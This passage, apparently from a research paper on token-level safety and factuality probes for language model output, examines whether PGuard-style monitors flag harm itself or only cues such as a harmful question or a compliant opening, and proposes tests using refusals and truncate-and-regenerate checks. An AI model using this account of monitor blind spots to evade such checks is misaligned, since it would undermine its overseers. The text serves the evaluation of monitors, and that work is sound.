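Of the unsafe responses PGuard detects, it flags 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. Like the average stopping point reported for the FineHarm monitor, this figure is measured from the start of the response rather than from where the harm begins. Many unsafe responses in public datasets turn harmful almost immediately, so the early flags may be right. But the versions of PGuard used for this measurement carry information from the question into their scores for the response, so a dangerous question could also be triggering the flags.

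Suppose a test contains 50 harmful answers to harmful questions and 50 harmless answers to harmless ones. A probe that fires on the first token whenever the question is harmful stops every harmful answer and no harmless one. If the test also includes 50 refusals of harmful questions, the probe stops all of them, and its false positive rate rises from 0 to 50%.

A probe that fires on a willing opening such as "Sure, here's how" would pass this harder test, still without reacting to anything harmful. To identify such a probe, we need responses that open the same way but stay harmless, like those in SingStreamBench's second tier. A developer who only wants to block harmful responses may still accept a probe that predicts them from the opening.

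For factual errors, we can make the outcome depend more directly on where the probe fires. Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1871." and the probe fires. The system deletes the flagged token and everything after it, then lets the model continue. If the probe fired on "1871", the model gets another chance to write the right year. If it fired on the full stop, the wrong year stays in the text.

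The new text could be better just because the model had a second try. To check for this, we should also restart from other randomly chosen names and dates in the same response, and compare the finished versions against a source. If restarting at the flagged tokens removes more errors, the locations the probe flags are useful, even if nobody has labelled any tokens.
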